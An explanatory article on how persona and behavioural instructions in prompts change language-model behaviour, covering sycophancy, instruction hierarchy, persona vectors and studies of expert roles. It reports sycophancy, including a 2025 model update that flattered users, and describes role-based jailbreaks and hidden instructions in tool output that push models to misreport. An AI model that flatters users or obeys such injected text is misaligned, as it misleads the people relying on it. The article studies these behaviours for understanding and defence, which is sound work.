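# Changing a language model's default behaviour with persona and behavioural instructions in the prompt

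## What is a behavioural section in a prompt?

A behavioural section is a marked part of a prompt that describes how a language model should behave, separate from the task and the material it works on. Developers write them because a general-purpose model has default habits that suit some tasks badly. For example, a model that tends to agree with the user is a pleasant assistant but a poor reviewer of research.

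A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes each token from its context, which is all the text available to it, including the instructions, the conversation so far, any attached documents and what it has already written of its reply. Everything else it uses is in its weights, which are numbers that training adjusted and that stay fixed while people use the model. Someone who cannot retrain a model can therefore change its behaviour mainly by changing the context.

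The system prompt is text that a developer or user places before the conversation, and models are trained to treat it as standing instructions. Companies use different names for it. *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's guide to its newest models, calls the equivalent a "developer message" and advises putting reusable instructions there as the first item of input. Most behavioural sections are in the system prompt, though a user can also paste one into an ordinary message.

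### Default behaviour and sycophancy

Default behaviour is what a model does on a task when the prompt doesn't specify how to behave. Some defaults concern style or working habits. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* notes that GPT-6 Astra tends towards lists and tables, and is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made an assumption. Other defaults affect whether the user can rely on the answer, such as sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising the user more than the evidence warrants.

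Cheng (2026) found in a *Science* study that when users asked for personal advice, AI models affirmed their actions 49% more often than human respondents did. According to Stanford University (2026), the models in that study endorsed the user's behaviour 47% of the time even when the prompt described something harmful, such as deceit or lawbreaking.

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports a much lower figure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an automatic classifier over about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives, and it flagged sycophancy in 9% of them. The two results are compatible because Cheng compared endorsement with a human baseline, while Anthropic's classifier flagged failures of candour, such as praise out of proportion to an idea's merit. The rate rose to 25% in conversations about relationships, and it was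 18% when users pushed back, compared with 9% when they did not. Claude Opus 4.7 had half its predecessor's rate on relationship questions, so the default that a prompt has to counter also varies between models.

Training on human approval encourages the habit. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the basic procedure: crowdworkers see two responses from a model and choose the more helpful and honest one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its scores then serve as the reward for further training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. If raters lean towards answers that affirm the user's view, the learned reward favours agreement too. For light training, and for a question in which the user holds a false belief, their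 result comes down to

change in agreement ≈ *β* × *p*(1 − *p*) × (*R*₁ − *R*₀)

where *β* is the strength of the training, *p* is the probability that the model agreed with the false belief beforehand, *R*₁ is the average reward for answers that agree and *R*₀ the average reward for answers that correct the user. Agreement rises whenever *R*₁ exceeds *R*₀. The middle term is largest when the model wavers between agreeing and correcting, and it shrinks to almost nothing when the model is already sure of its answer. Under heavier training a few rare answers with very high rewards can reverse the direction, so the averages alone no longer settle it.

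In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave an early assessment that several changes had combined to cause this, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Staff changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night and began restoring the previous model the next day, which took about 24 hours. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025), by the software developer Willison, shows that the old prompt included an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and the new one included "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." OpenAI later confirmed that the old phrase had not caused the fault and that the new prompt was a stopgap. It said the stopgap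 mitigated much of the harm but gave no figure.

### An example in four parts

The behavioural section below instructs a model to review a research report critically. The italic labels mark its parts and would not appear in the prompt.

> **Reviewing research reports.** *Persona instruction:* You are an experienced referee for a scientific journal. *Behavioural instructions:* Check every figure in the text against the table it cites. For each main conclusion, name the evidence and decide whether it is strong enough. For each flaw, identify the passage and explain why it matters. If a claim holds up, say so plainly and move on. Do not praise the report or soften a finding to please its author. *Scope statement:* These instructions apply when the user asks you to assess a research report. They do not apply to summaries, translations, edits of wording or ordinary conversation. *Closing repetition:*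 Above all, check every figure against its table and judge each conclusion by its evidence.

A persona instruction assigns the model a role or identity. Telling it to act as a referee, for example, should prompt behaviours such as reading closely and demanding evidence, without the writer having to list them. But the writer does not control which other traits come with the role. The model may also adopt referees' stiff prose and their tendency to reject papers. Only testing can show whether a role improves the substance of a review as well as its tone.

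Behavioural instructions directly describe what the model should do. They are easier to test than the role because anyone who reads the finished review can check whether it compares the figures with the tables and gives a passage for each flaw. The ban on praise works against sycophancy. The sentence about sound claims guards against the opposite fault, over-correction, in which a change in behaviour goes too far. Here, that would mean a model so critical that it rejects sound claims.

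A scope statement limits the tasks, materials or actions to which an instruction applies. It is necessary because a system prompt stays in the context for the whole conversation. A user who has finished with the review and asks for a translation of the abstract does not want a list of methodological objections. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the company's guide for current Claude models, includes a block of instructions about medicine doses that opens with a scope statement limiting it to cases where the person explicitly says the medicine is for a child.

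Repetition means stating the same instruction more than once within one prompt. (A reminder is an instruction repeated later in the conversation.) Here the last sentence restates the two most important demands, in the hope that the model will still follow them after reading everything else. Current advice disputes repetition more directly than the other three parts, since OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* tells developers to state each instruction once.

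### Other ways to change a model's behaviour

A developer who wants a critical reviewer could also put examples in the prompt, such as two or three reports, each with a good review. Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure, but they take up more room than instructions, and the model may copy their incidental features. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights by training it on suitable data, so that the new behaviour becomes the default and needs no prompt. This requires data, computing power and access to a training service, and undoing it means going back to another version of the model. A third method leaves the weights unchanged and alters the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text, for example by adding a fixed quantity that pushes its output towards criticism. This requires access to the model's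 internals, which most commercial services do not offer. A behavioural section requires only the ability to write text, and its author can read it, revise it in a minute and leave it out of the next request. However, it takes up part of the context window whenever it is used, and the model may not follow it.

### From the 2021 prompt to trained defaults

In the early days of language-model assistants, a prompt supplied the assistant's whole character. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic describe an example in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their models, which had up to 52 billion parameters (weights), had learned only to continue text. To make them behave as a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant, the researchers placed 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before the user's first message. Two of the researchers had written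 the conversations without careful tuning. The prompt consisted of demonstrations rather than instructions, but it served as a behavioural section because the models took on the persona that the conversations implied.

Although none of the conversations included a refusal, the models often avoided harmful behaviour. The prompt improved the models' choices between better and worse answers on about 200 test comparisons written by the researchers, and it made generated text less toxic. On programming tests, it made the smaller models worse and the two largest noticeably better. The prompt's length helped only a little. Human raters preferred the full prompt to a version containing a single conversation 56% of the time for the second-largest model and 53% for the largest. Askell and colleagues feared that a prompt might produce a facade of honesty that imitates the training data. Similarly, a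 reviewer prompt could make a model sound critical without giving substantive criticism.

A prompt of 4,600 words was expensive to carry around, so the researchers looked for a way to move its effect into the weights. Simply fine-tuning on the prompt would not do. They illustrated why with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with that list in its context expects 64 to come next. A model fine-tuned on the list has learned that such lists are common, and does not expect to begin at 64. Their solution, context distillation, trains a model without the prompt to make the predictions that the original model makes with it. The training minimises

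*L*(*θ*) = *D*_KL( *p*₀(*X* | *C*) ‖ *p*_θ(*X*) )

where *C* is the prompt, *X* is ordinary text, *p*₀ is the original model, *p*_θ is the model in training, and *D*_KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the second set of probabilities departs from the first. In practice the researchers put the prompt in front of many text samples, ran the largest model over them, and stored the 50 most probable continuations at each token. They then trained models of every size to reproduce those probabilities with the prompt removed.

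The distilled models matched the prompted ones on many of the tests. Raters still preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues took as weak evidence of a small loss from distillation. Behaviour that begins in a prompt can thus become a model's default. Developers have since come to rely on training, including the training on human preferences described above, to set an assistant's general manner. A behavioural section now modifies defaults that the model already has.

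### Behavioural sections in current practice

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish guides with ready-made behavioural sections for developers to copy. The guides are good evidence of normal practice, but weaker evidence of how these sections affect a model's behaviour, because most of the samples come without published measurements.

Anthropic's guide offers two opposite prompt blocks for models that can edit files and use tools. Without either, a request such as "can you suggest some changes" sometimes produces suggestions when the user wanted edits. Under `default_to_action`, the model should make changes by default, infer the most useful likely action when the user's intent is unclear, and look up missing details with its tools. Under `do_not_act_before_instructions`, it should leave files alone unless the user clearly requests a change, and respond to ambiguous requests with information and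 recommendations. A user who plainly orders an edit should get one under either block, so the default decides only what happens when the request is ambiguous. Neither block assigns a role, so a behavioural section doesn't need a persona instruction. The second block ends by restating its opening instruction, much as the referee example does.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* instead separates personality from collaboration style. Personality covers how the assistant sounds, including its warmth, directness, formality and humour. Collaboration style covers when it asks questions, makes assumptions and checks its work, and how it handles uncertainty. OpenAI recommends keeping both short and says that neither should replace clear goals and success criteria. Its suggested template for complex prompts opens with a role of one or two sentences, followed by headed sections for personality, goal,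 success criteria, constraints, output and stopping conditions.

Distinguishing personality from collaboration style is useful for critical review because sycophancy can involve both. Praise and softened wording belong to personality, while accepting a figure without checking the table belongs to collaboration style. A prompt that changes only personality can produce a blunt review that misses the same errors as a friendly one. In the referee example, the ban on praise addresses how the review sounds, and most of the other behavioural instructions address how the model does the review.

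A finished product may contain many such sections. Willison quotes Claude describing its own context as a core prompt followed by separate blocks for memory, web search, file creation and any other features enabled in the session. A developer's section may therefore share the context with instructions on quite different subjects.

Behavioural sections also go out of date when the model's defaults change. Anthropic includes a block against excessive bullet points in its guide, but warns that on Claude Fable 5.1, which already formats less than earlier models, the block can suppress structure that the content needs. OpenAI likewise asks developers who move to GPT-6.2 to revisit instructions such as "be concise", because GPT-6.2 Astra writes more concisely by default.

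## Why does text in a prompt change how a model behaves?

A language model computes every token from its context, so adding text to the context changes the probability of everything that follows. There are two main explanations for why an instruction to be critical makes criticism more likely rather than less. On the mixture account, a model has learned to imitate many kinds of speaker, and the prompt is evidence about which kind is speaking. On the obedience account, developers have trained the model to carry out instructions and to rank them by source.

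### Conditioning on the context

Given a context, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software that runs it picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

*p*(reply | context) = *p*(*t*₁ | context) × *p*(*t*₂ | context, *t*₁) × *p*(*t*₃ | context, *t*₁, *t*₂) × …

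where *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a user attaches a research report and asks for an opinion, and the reply has got as far as "The main conclusion is". Without a behavioural section, the model might give "convincing" a probability of 60% and "unsupported" 5%. With the referee instructions in the context, the figures might be 30% and 35%. (These numbers are invented.) The weights are identical in both cases, and deleting the instructions brings back the original probabilities.

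Small shifts in token probabilities add up because each chosen token becomes part of the context for the next. A review that opens with an objection is more likely to contain further objections. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this effect in attacks on safety training. If an attacker gets the model to begin its reply by agreeing to a harmful request, the most probable continuation is to comply.

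A model learns to link the word "referee" with objections during pre-training, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of mostly human text. The next token depends on who is writing. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Because they persist, a model that infers them from the start of a text can predict the rest better.

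A description alone can be enough to make a model behave a certain way. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training had included no examples of it doing so.

### The prompt as evidence about a character

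The mixture account treats the model's output as a weighted blend of what different characters would write:

*p*(reply | prompt) = Σ *p*(character | prompt) × *p*(reply | character, prompt)

The sum runs over all the characters the model can imitate. A prompt changes the weights, *p*(character | prompt), by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. For two characters, a critic and an agreeable assistant, it is simplest in odds:

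odds after the prompt = odds before the prompt × *p*(prompt | critic) / *p*(prompt | agreeable assistant)

The final fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares the prompt's probability in a text where a critic replies to its probability in a text where an agreeable assistant replies.

Suppose the odds of a critic versus an agreeable assistant start at 1 to 9, and each sentence of the prompt is three times as probable in the critic's text as in the assistant's. If each sentence's ratio is unaffected by the other sentences, every sentence triples the odds.

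| Independent sentences | Odds of critic to agreeable assistant | Weight of the critic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| 4 | 81 to 9 | 90% |

The second and third sentences each add 25 percentage points and the fourth only 15, although all of them multiply the odds by the same amount. A sentence changes behaviour most when the two characters are about equally likely.

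Repeating a sentence does not triple the odds again, because the ratio for the second copy depends on the first already being there. A prompt that contains "check every figure" once may well contain it twice, whichever character replies. If the second copy is only 1.2 times as probable in the critic's text, the odds go from 3 to 9 to 3.6 to 9, and the critic's weight rises from 25% to 29%, whereas a new sentence would have raised it to 50%. A paraphrase should fall somewhere in between. These results follow from the account's assumptions, and only experiments can show how much effect repetition has in practice.

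The starting odds depend on post-training, the later training on conversations and human preferences that gives the model its default character, often called the Assistant. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) applies the mixture account to models fresh from pre-training, but argues that post-training removes their flexibility to take on a personality that fits the context. An experiment in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) suggests that some of this flexibility survives. The researchers measured how improbable text that a model had written in a role was to the same model as the default Assistant. At first, the tokens were much more improbable than a matched baseline, but they became less so as the text went on. This is what one would expect if post-training makes the Assistant much more likely at the start, but enough evidence can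 outweigh that.

### Two mathematical versions

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the mixture account into theorems, which they call behaviour expectation bounds. They score every sentence from −1 to +1 on some behaviour, such as politeness, and define a model's behaviour expectation as its average score. They then split the model's output distribution into two components:

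*P* = *αP*₋ + (1 − *α*)*P*₊

*P*₋ is badly behaved, *P*₊ is well behaved, and *α* is the weight of *P*₋ before any prompt. The main theorem assumes that *α* is above zero and that *P*₋ keeps an average score no higher than some negative number *γ*, whatever the prompt. It also assumes that the components are distinguishable, so that each sentence drawn from *P*₋ raises the log odds in its favour by more than *β* on average. Under these assumptions, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below *γ* + *ε*, for any small *ε*, and its length in sentences is

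(1/*β*) × (log 1/*α* + log 1/*ε* + log 4)

Because *α* appears inside a logarithm, rare behaviours are not much harder to bring out than common ones. If each sentence triples the odds, a behaviour that is a thousand times rarer needs only about six more sentences.

A further theorem covers a protective prompt placed before the user's text, such as a system prompt. If there are also limits on how much one sentence can shift the odds, the amount of text needed to overcome the protective prompt grows in proportion to that prompt's length. The protective prompt therefore delays the change but does not rule it out. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies also count as evidence, so the user has to supply even more text.

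Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from Meta. Since nobody can extract the components of a real model, they fine-tuned a copy to show the negative side of agreeableness and used sentences from that copy as prompts. They estimated that about three sentences would make the original model behave the same way, and its behaviour did change at about that length. The model's default protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. This supports the mechanism, but the copy is a stand-in for a component, and the prompts were in the voice of the unwanted character, whereas the behavioural section of a prompt usually describes the behaviour it asks for.

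Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a similar formula to measured behaviour. They filled the context with up to 128 question-and-answer examples in which the model appeared to answer as a particular persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say, and the answer was yes or no. In some runs they also steered the model by altering its activations. Their formula for the log odds of the persona is

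log odds = *b* + *a* × *m* + *g* × *N*^(1 − *r*)

where *b* is the starting log odds, *m* the strength of the steering, *N* the number of examples, and *a*, *g* and *r* are constants fitted to the data. Steering has the same effect as changing the prior odds, and the examples are the evidence. The share of answers that matched the persona rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, as the formula predicts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 on data left out of the fitting.

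Evidence in this formula grows more slowly than the number of examples, even though the examples were all different. If 1 − *r* were one half, four times as many examples would give only twice as much evidence. The constant tripling in the table is therefore probably too high for a long prompt. The main tests used yes-or-no personas and models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The contexts contained examples rather than instructions, and the researchers did not test repeated sentences.

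### Obedience and the instruction hierarchy

One plain instruction often changes a model's behaviour at once, without evidence building up gradually. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models from 2024 single formatting rules, such as a minimum number of sentences, and the models followed them 75% to 91% of the time. Post-training rewards replies that do what the instructions ask, and this obedience account is a more direct and natural explanation than the model adopting a character who writes at least ten sentences.

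Model providers also train models to handle conflicting instructions by following an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by where they come from. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues and gives OpenAI's current order as system, developer, user and tool. Here "system" means the company that provides the model, and "tool" means text that comes back from a web search, a file or another program. The model should apply each source's instructions in that order, keeping only the replies that satisfy them and ignoring any instructions that would leave no possible reply. If a developer asks for a critical review and the user wants it in French, the model should write a critical review in French. If the user asks for nothing but praise, the model should still write a critical review.

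Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow this order by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. A second model wrote messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break a higher-ranking rule, and a short program checked each reply and gave a reward if it followed the rule. Average performance on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The model became slightly worse at ordinary conversation, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

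Tests by outside researchers show that models vary widely in how reliably they follow the system prompt when the user contradicts it. Geng and colleagues put one rule in the system prompt and a contradictory one in the user's message, such as at least ten sentences versus fewer than five. Replies followed the system prompt's rule only 9.6% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the model. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 newer model configurations, which followed the system prompt in an average of 84.6% of conflicts with the user. GPT 5.4 did so in 98.3%. The two studies used different tasks, so the gap between their results is only a rough measure of progress.

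Two results from McCauley and colleagues matter for behavioural sections. First, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the researchers added clauses to the system prompt's rule, including an instruction to ignore attempts to override it. Second, many models were vulnerable to instructions hidden in tool output. Models resisted these in 69.6% of cases on average, and in only 45.4% when the hidden text told them to misreport the information they had been given, though Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every hidden instruction in the test. A model that opens a research report through a tool could meet such an instruction in the report, perhaps one telling it to call the results sound.

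### Persona directions inside models

Researchers can also look for characters in a model's activations. A common method is to average the activations over each of two contrasting sets of replies and subtract one average from the other. The difference gives a direction, and researchers can test whether it affects behaviour by adding or subtracting a multiple of it while the model runs.

Chen and colleagues used this method in 2025 to find what they called persona vectors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the process starts from a plain description of a trait, and that the vector is the difference between the average activations of two groups. Subtracting a multiple of the vector suppresses the trait. Marks and colleagues report that the traits included sycophancy, a tendency to make things up, and "evil", and that adding a vector produced the matching behaviour.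 They also report that system prompts, examples in the context and training data all shift a model along these directions. An instruction not to flatter may therefore work partly by reducing the model's activation along the sycophancy vector, which researchers can also measure and change directly.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied the method to whole characters in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as editor and ghost, and asked the model 240 questions under each prompt. After discarding replies that did not fit the role, they averaged the model's activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the default Assistant minus the average for the roles. It closely matches the direction in which the roles differ most.

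Steering a model away from the Assistant end made it more likely to take on a role completely. When prompted to be an economist, Qwen normally still described itself as a language model from Alibaba, but after steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant end reduced harmful answers to prompts that used a role to get round safety training. Without steering, those prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time.

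The axis seems to come largely from pre-training. Lu and colleagues took it from two post-trained models and used it to steer versions that had only been pre-trained. Steering towards the Assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals. This fits the idea that post-training selects and adjusts a character the model could already imitate. But none of the models was at the frontier or used extended reasoning, and a single direction is unlikely to capture everything about the Assistant.

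The reviewer and evaluator roles are close to the Assistant end of the axis, so adopting one requires only a small move away from the default character. The axis measures resemblance to the Assistant, not agreement with the user, so these positions don't show whether a reviewer persona reduces sycophancy.

### Where the two accounts differ

The accounts differ on how much the source of an instruction should matter. On the obedience account, the same sentence should affect the model more in the system prompt than in a user's message, because training has given the system prompt higher priority. On the mixture account, the sentence's position matters only as a clue to who is speaking, and other clues could easily outweigh it.

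Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, compared the effects of formal rank and social backing in Llama 3.1 8B, using pairs of contradictory rules. In some pairs, one rule was in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. In others, both were in the user's message and one had social backing, such as the support of most professionals in a survey. Zeng estimated how much the words of each rule contributed to the first token of the reply. The system prompt's rule contributed at least as much as its rival in 6.5% of cases, while the rule with majority support did so in 71%. These figures measure influence, not whether the model obeyed, but they suggest that familiar social cues counted for more than the formal label in this model. Zeng also found that the activations encoded the two kinds of conflict along clearly different directions, so rank and social evidence may work through partly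 separate mechanisms.

The results for GPT-5-Mini and GPT 5.4 show that training can make the label affect behaviour much more than it did in this small model. When neither rule has priority, a model's existing tendencies can determine which one it follows. Geng and colleagues put both rules in the user's message without ranking them, and all six models favoured lowercase over capitals. The researchers suggest this may be because lowercase is so common in training text.

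The accounts also make different predictions about traits that the prompt never mentions, and here the evidence favours the mixture account. If a model simply obeys, a role should change only what the prompt asks for, but if the role is evidence about a character, other traits should change too. Lu and colleagues gave models each of their 275 roles, asked an unrelated question and then made a harmful request. Models tended to comply more often the further the role had moved them from the Assistant (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). Distance was not the only factor, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant but "demon" led to more harmful answers.

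## What does a persona change, and what does it cost?

A role changes traits that the prompt never mentions. In experiments since 2023, however, an expert role has seldom raised accuracy on questions with a known answer, although many prompt writers have assumed that it does. On open-ended tasks, an expert role usually makes answers more specialised and complete, but it can also make them harder to read, and it makes models break exact instructions more often.

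### The early belief in expert roles

The best-known support for expert roles came from Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpertPrompting*. They had GPT-3.5 write a description of a suitable expert for each of 52,000 instructions, then answer the instruction with that description in the prompt. GPT-4 compared 500 of these answers with ordinary ones, and rated the expert answer better in 48.5% of cases and the ordinary one better in 23%.

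GPT-4 judged general quality and did not check facts. The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108, and AI judges tend to favour length. The descriptions also contained part of the answer. For "Describe the structure of an atom", the description of the physicist already mentioned a nucleus of protons and neutrons with electrons in shells around it. According to *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024), the method improved accuracy on a set of reasoning tests by only 1% on average, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.21).

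Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) published the first large negative result in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They tested 162 roles, such as lawyer, ecologist, mother and stranger, on open models from four families. The models answered 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. No role did significantly better than a prompt without one, and some did worse. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than roles that did not.

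Zheng and colleagues also picked the best role for each question after seeing the results, which raised accuracy significantly. This is weak evidence that choosing roles well could improve accuracy, because 162 attempts at a four-option question will often include a correct one by luck. When they tried to predict the best role in advance, their methods often did no better than choosing at random.

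Giving a model a persona changes its answers. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" on seven models. Behaviour varied more between personas than between paraphrases on every model and dataset, so sensitivity to wording does not fully explain the variation.

### Expert, mismatched and ignorant roles

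Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, repeated the test with newer models and harder questions. They used 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a test in biology, physics and chemistry on which people with PhDs in the relevant field score 65%. They added 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. Six models from OpenAI and Google, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered every question 25 times under each prompt. Some prompts gave the model the persona of a world-class expert in the question's subject, and others that of an expert in a neighbouring or unrelated subject. Three gave it the persona of someone who knew little: a layperson, a young child, or a toddler who believes the moon is made of cheese.

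On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably beat the plain prompt on any model, even when the expertise matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, no expert role significantly improved five of the six models, and there were nine significant losses. All five expert roles helped the sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the engineering expert added 8.9 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no such gain.

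The ignorant roles had clearer effects. All three lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, and the toddler role lowered GPT-4o's. But the young child role raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 points. Basil and colleagues treat this as a quirk of that model, and a few odd results are likely among so many combinations of prompt and model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played an expert in an unrelated field, it refused to answer in about 10.6 of the 25 attempts per question, usually citing a lack of expertise.

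### What a role ought to do

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, set out three requirements for a role. A role with relevant expertise should do at least as well as no role. Details unrelated to the task, such as a name or a favourite colour, should make no difference. Relevant attributes, such as education, should move performance in the expected direction. If *M*(*p*) is a model's accuracy on a task with role *p*, and *M*(∅) is its accuracy with no role, the first two requirements are

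*M*(expert) − *M*(∅) ≥ 0

min [*M*(*p*) − *M*(∅)] = 0, taking the minimum over all irrelevant roles *p*

For the third, the researchers rank the roles by accuracy and calculate how closely the ranking matches the expected order, on a scale from 1 for full agreement to −1 for a complete reversal.

The tests covered nine open models and 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The models met the first requirement on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert, in most cases because the role made no significant difference. They often failed the second requirement. The worst name or colour changed accuracy significantly on 14% to 59% of tasks, usually for the worse, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. Taking the worst of twelve names or six colours exaggerates the typical effect, but irrelevant details also lowered accuracy on average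 in a separate regression. Larger models were no more robust than small ones.

Relevant attributes had small effects. Each step up in education added 0.7 percentage points on average, each step closer to the subject of the question added 0.2, and each step from a broad expert to a narrow one added 0.8. The last figure comes from roles that another model wrote after reading the question, such as an expert in "properties of the ceiling function" for a mathematics problem. Like the physicist's description in ExpertPrompting, these roles contain hints about the question, which may explain some of the gain.

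The researchers tried to remove the unwanted effects by adding instructions. One version told the model that irrelevant attributes should not affect the quality of the answer. Another had the model answer without a role and then revise the answer in the role, and a third combined the two. These measures reduced the harm from irrelevant attributes and kept the expert roles harmless in models of 70 billion parameters or more, but they lowered performance in smaller models.

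### Tasks that gain and tasks that lose

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) propose in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that a role helps with behaviour that models learn in post-training, such as tone, format and refusing harmful requests, but hurts the recall of facts from pre-training. They tested twelve roles at three lengths on six models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

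Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a minimal one and 66.3% with a long one. On MT-Bench, where an AI judge scores open-ended answers from 1 to 10, expert roles raised scores by 0.65 points for extracting information from a text and 0.60 for science and engineering, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. A "safety monitor" role raised the rate at which a model refused harmful requests on JailbreakBench, a collection of attacks on safety training, from 53.2% to 70.9%. The long version of that role raised refusals about twice as much as the minimal one, so longer descriptions increased both the loss of accuracy on MMLU and the gain in safety.

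Some of the apparent loss of knowledge may be a failure to follow instructions. With expert roles, Llama 3.1 8B's score on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Forgetting the facts would not push the score below chance. The model more likely stopped giving its answers in a form that the scoring program could read.

Training also affected the results. In two models that had learned to reason by training on outputs from DeepSeek's R1, every role improved reasoning, coding and science answers, whether or not it suited the question. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the extra text, which seems to prompt longer reasoning.

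Choosing the matching expert for each category raised Qwen2.5 7B's overall score only from 71.8 to 72.2, because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Hu and colleagues then built a system, PRISM, that uses a role's behaviour only where it helps. The model answers a set of questions with and without a role, then judges the two answers in both orders. The answers that win both times become training data for a small add-on to the weights, and a second component learns when to use it. PRISM raised the overall score to 73.5 and left accuracy on MMLU unchanged. A developer who works only with prompts can do something similar by including the role only on tasks where it helps.

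### The same real tasks with and without a role

Multiple-choice tests are a limited guide to tasks with no single right answer, such as a research review. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), Ji, Lee and colleagues instead used tasks set by real users. They searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for requests that assigned a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist, and wrote each request in two versions that differed only in the role. They discarded tasks that depended on the role. They added the same one to three rules to both versions, choosing rules that a program can check, such as a word count, a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. Each of eight models then worked through about 1,340 pairs in conversations of up to five turns, with Qwen3.5 397B playing the user.

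A program counted a reply as correct only if it obeyed all the rules. For the other measures, Qwen3.5 397B judged each reply by answering three to seven yes-or-no questions about it. The questions came from the version of the task without the role and were the same for both replies. The share of favourable answers became a score from 1 to 5. Expert depth covers priorities, trade-offs and unusual cases. Procedural fidelity measures whether a plan, table or piece of code is complete enough to use. Non-fabrication measures whether the reply avoids names, statistics and citations that nothing in the conversation supports. The judge didn't look anything up, so details in a reply with a low score lacked support but may still be true.

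The table shows the score with the role minus the score without it, in percentage points. On the 1-to-5 scales, Ji and colleagues count one point as 20 percentage points.

| Model | Expert depth | Procedural fidelity | Instruction following | Non-fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | +19.8 | +13.7 | −24.5 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +18.5 | +12.5 | −27.0 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | +19.6 | +12.5 | −27.1 | +0.1 |
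| Qwen3.5 397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 | +0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 | −1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 | −0.8 |

Depth rose most in the Qwen models. One task asked for a method, with code, to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction pipeline. When the prompt included "as a data scientist", it chose techniques for data in which few patients have sepsis. It also pointed out that the large amounts of fluid doctors normally give for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. The depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

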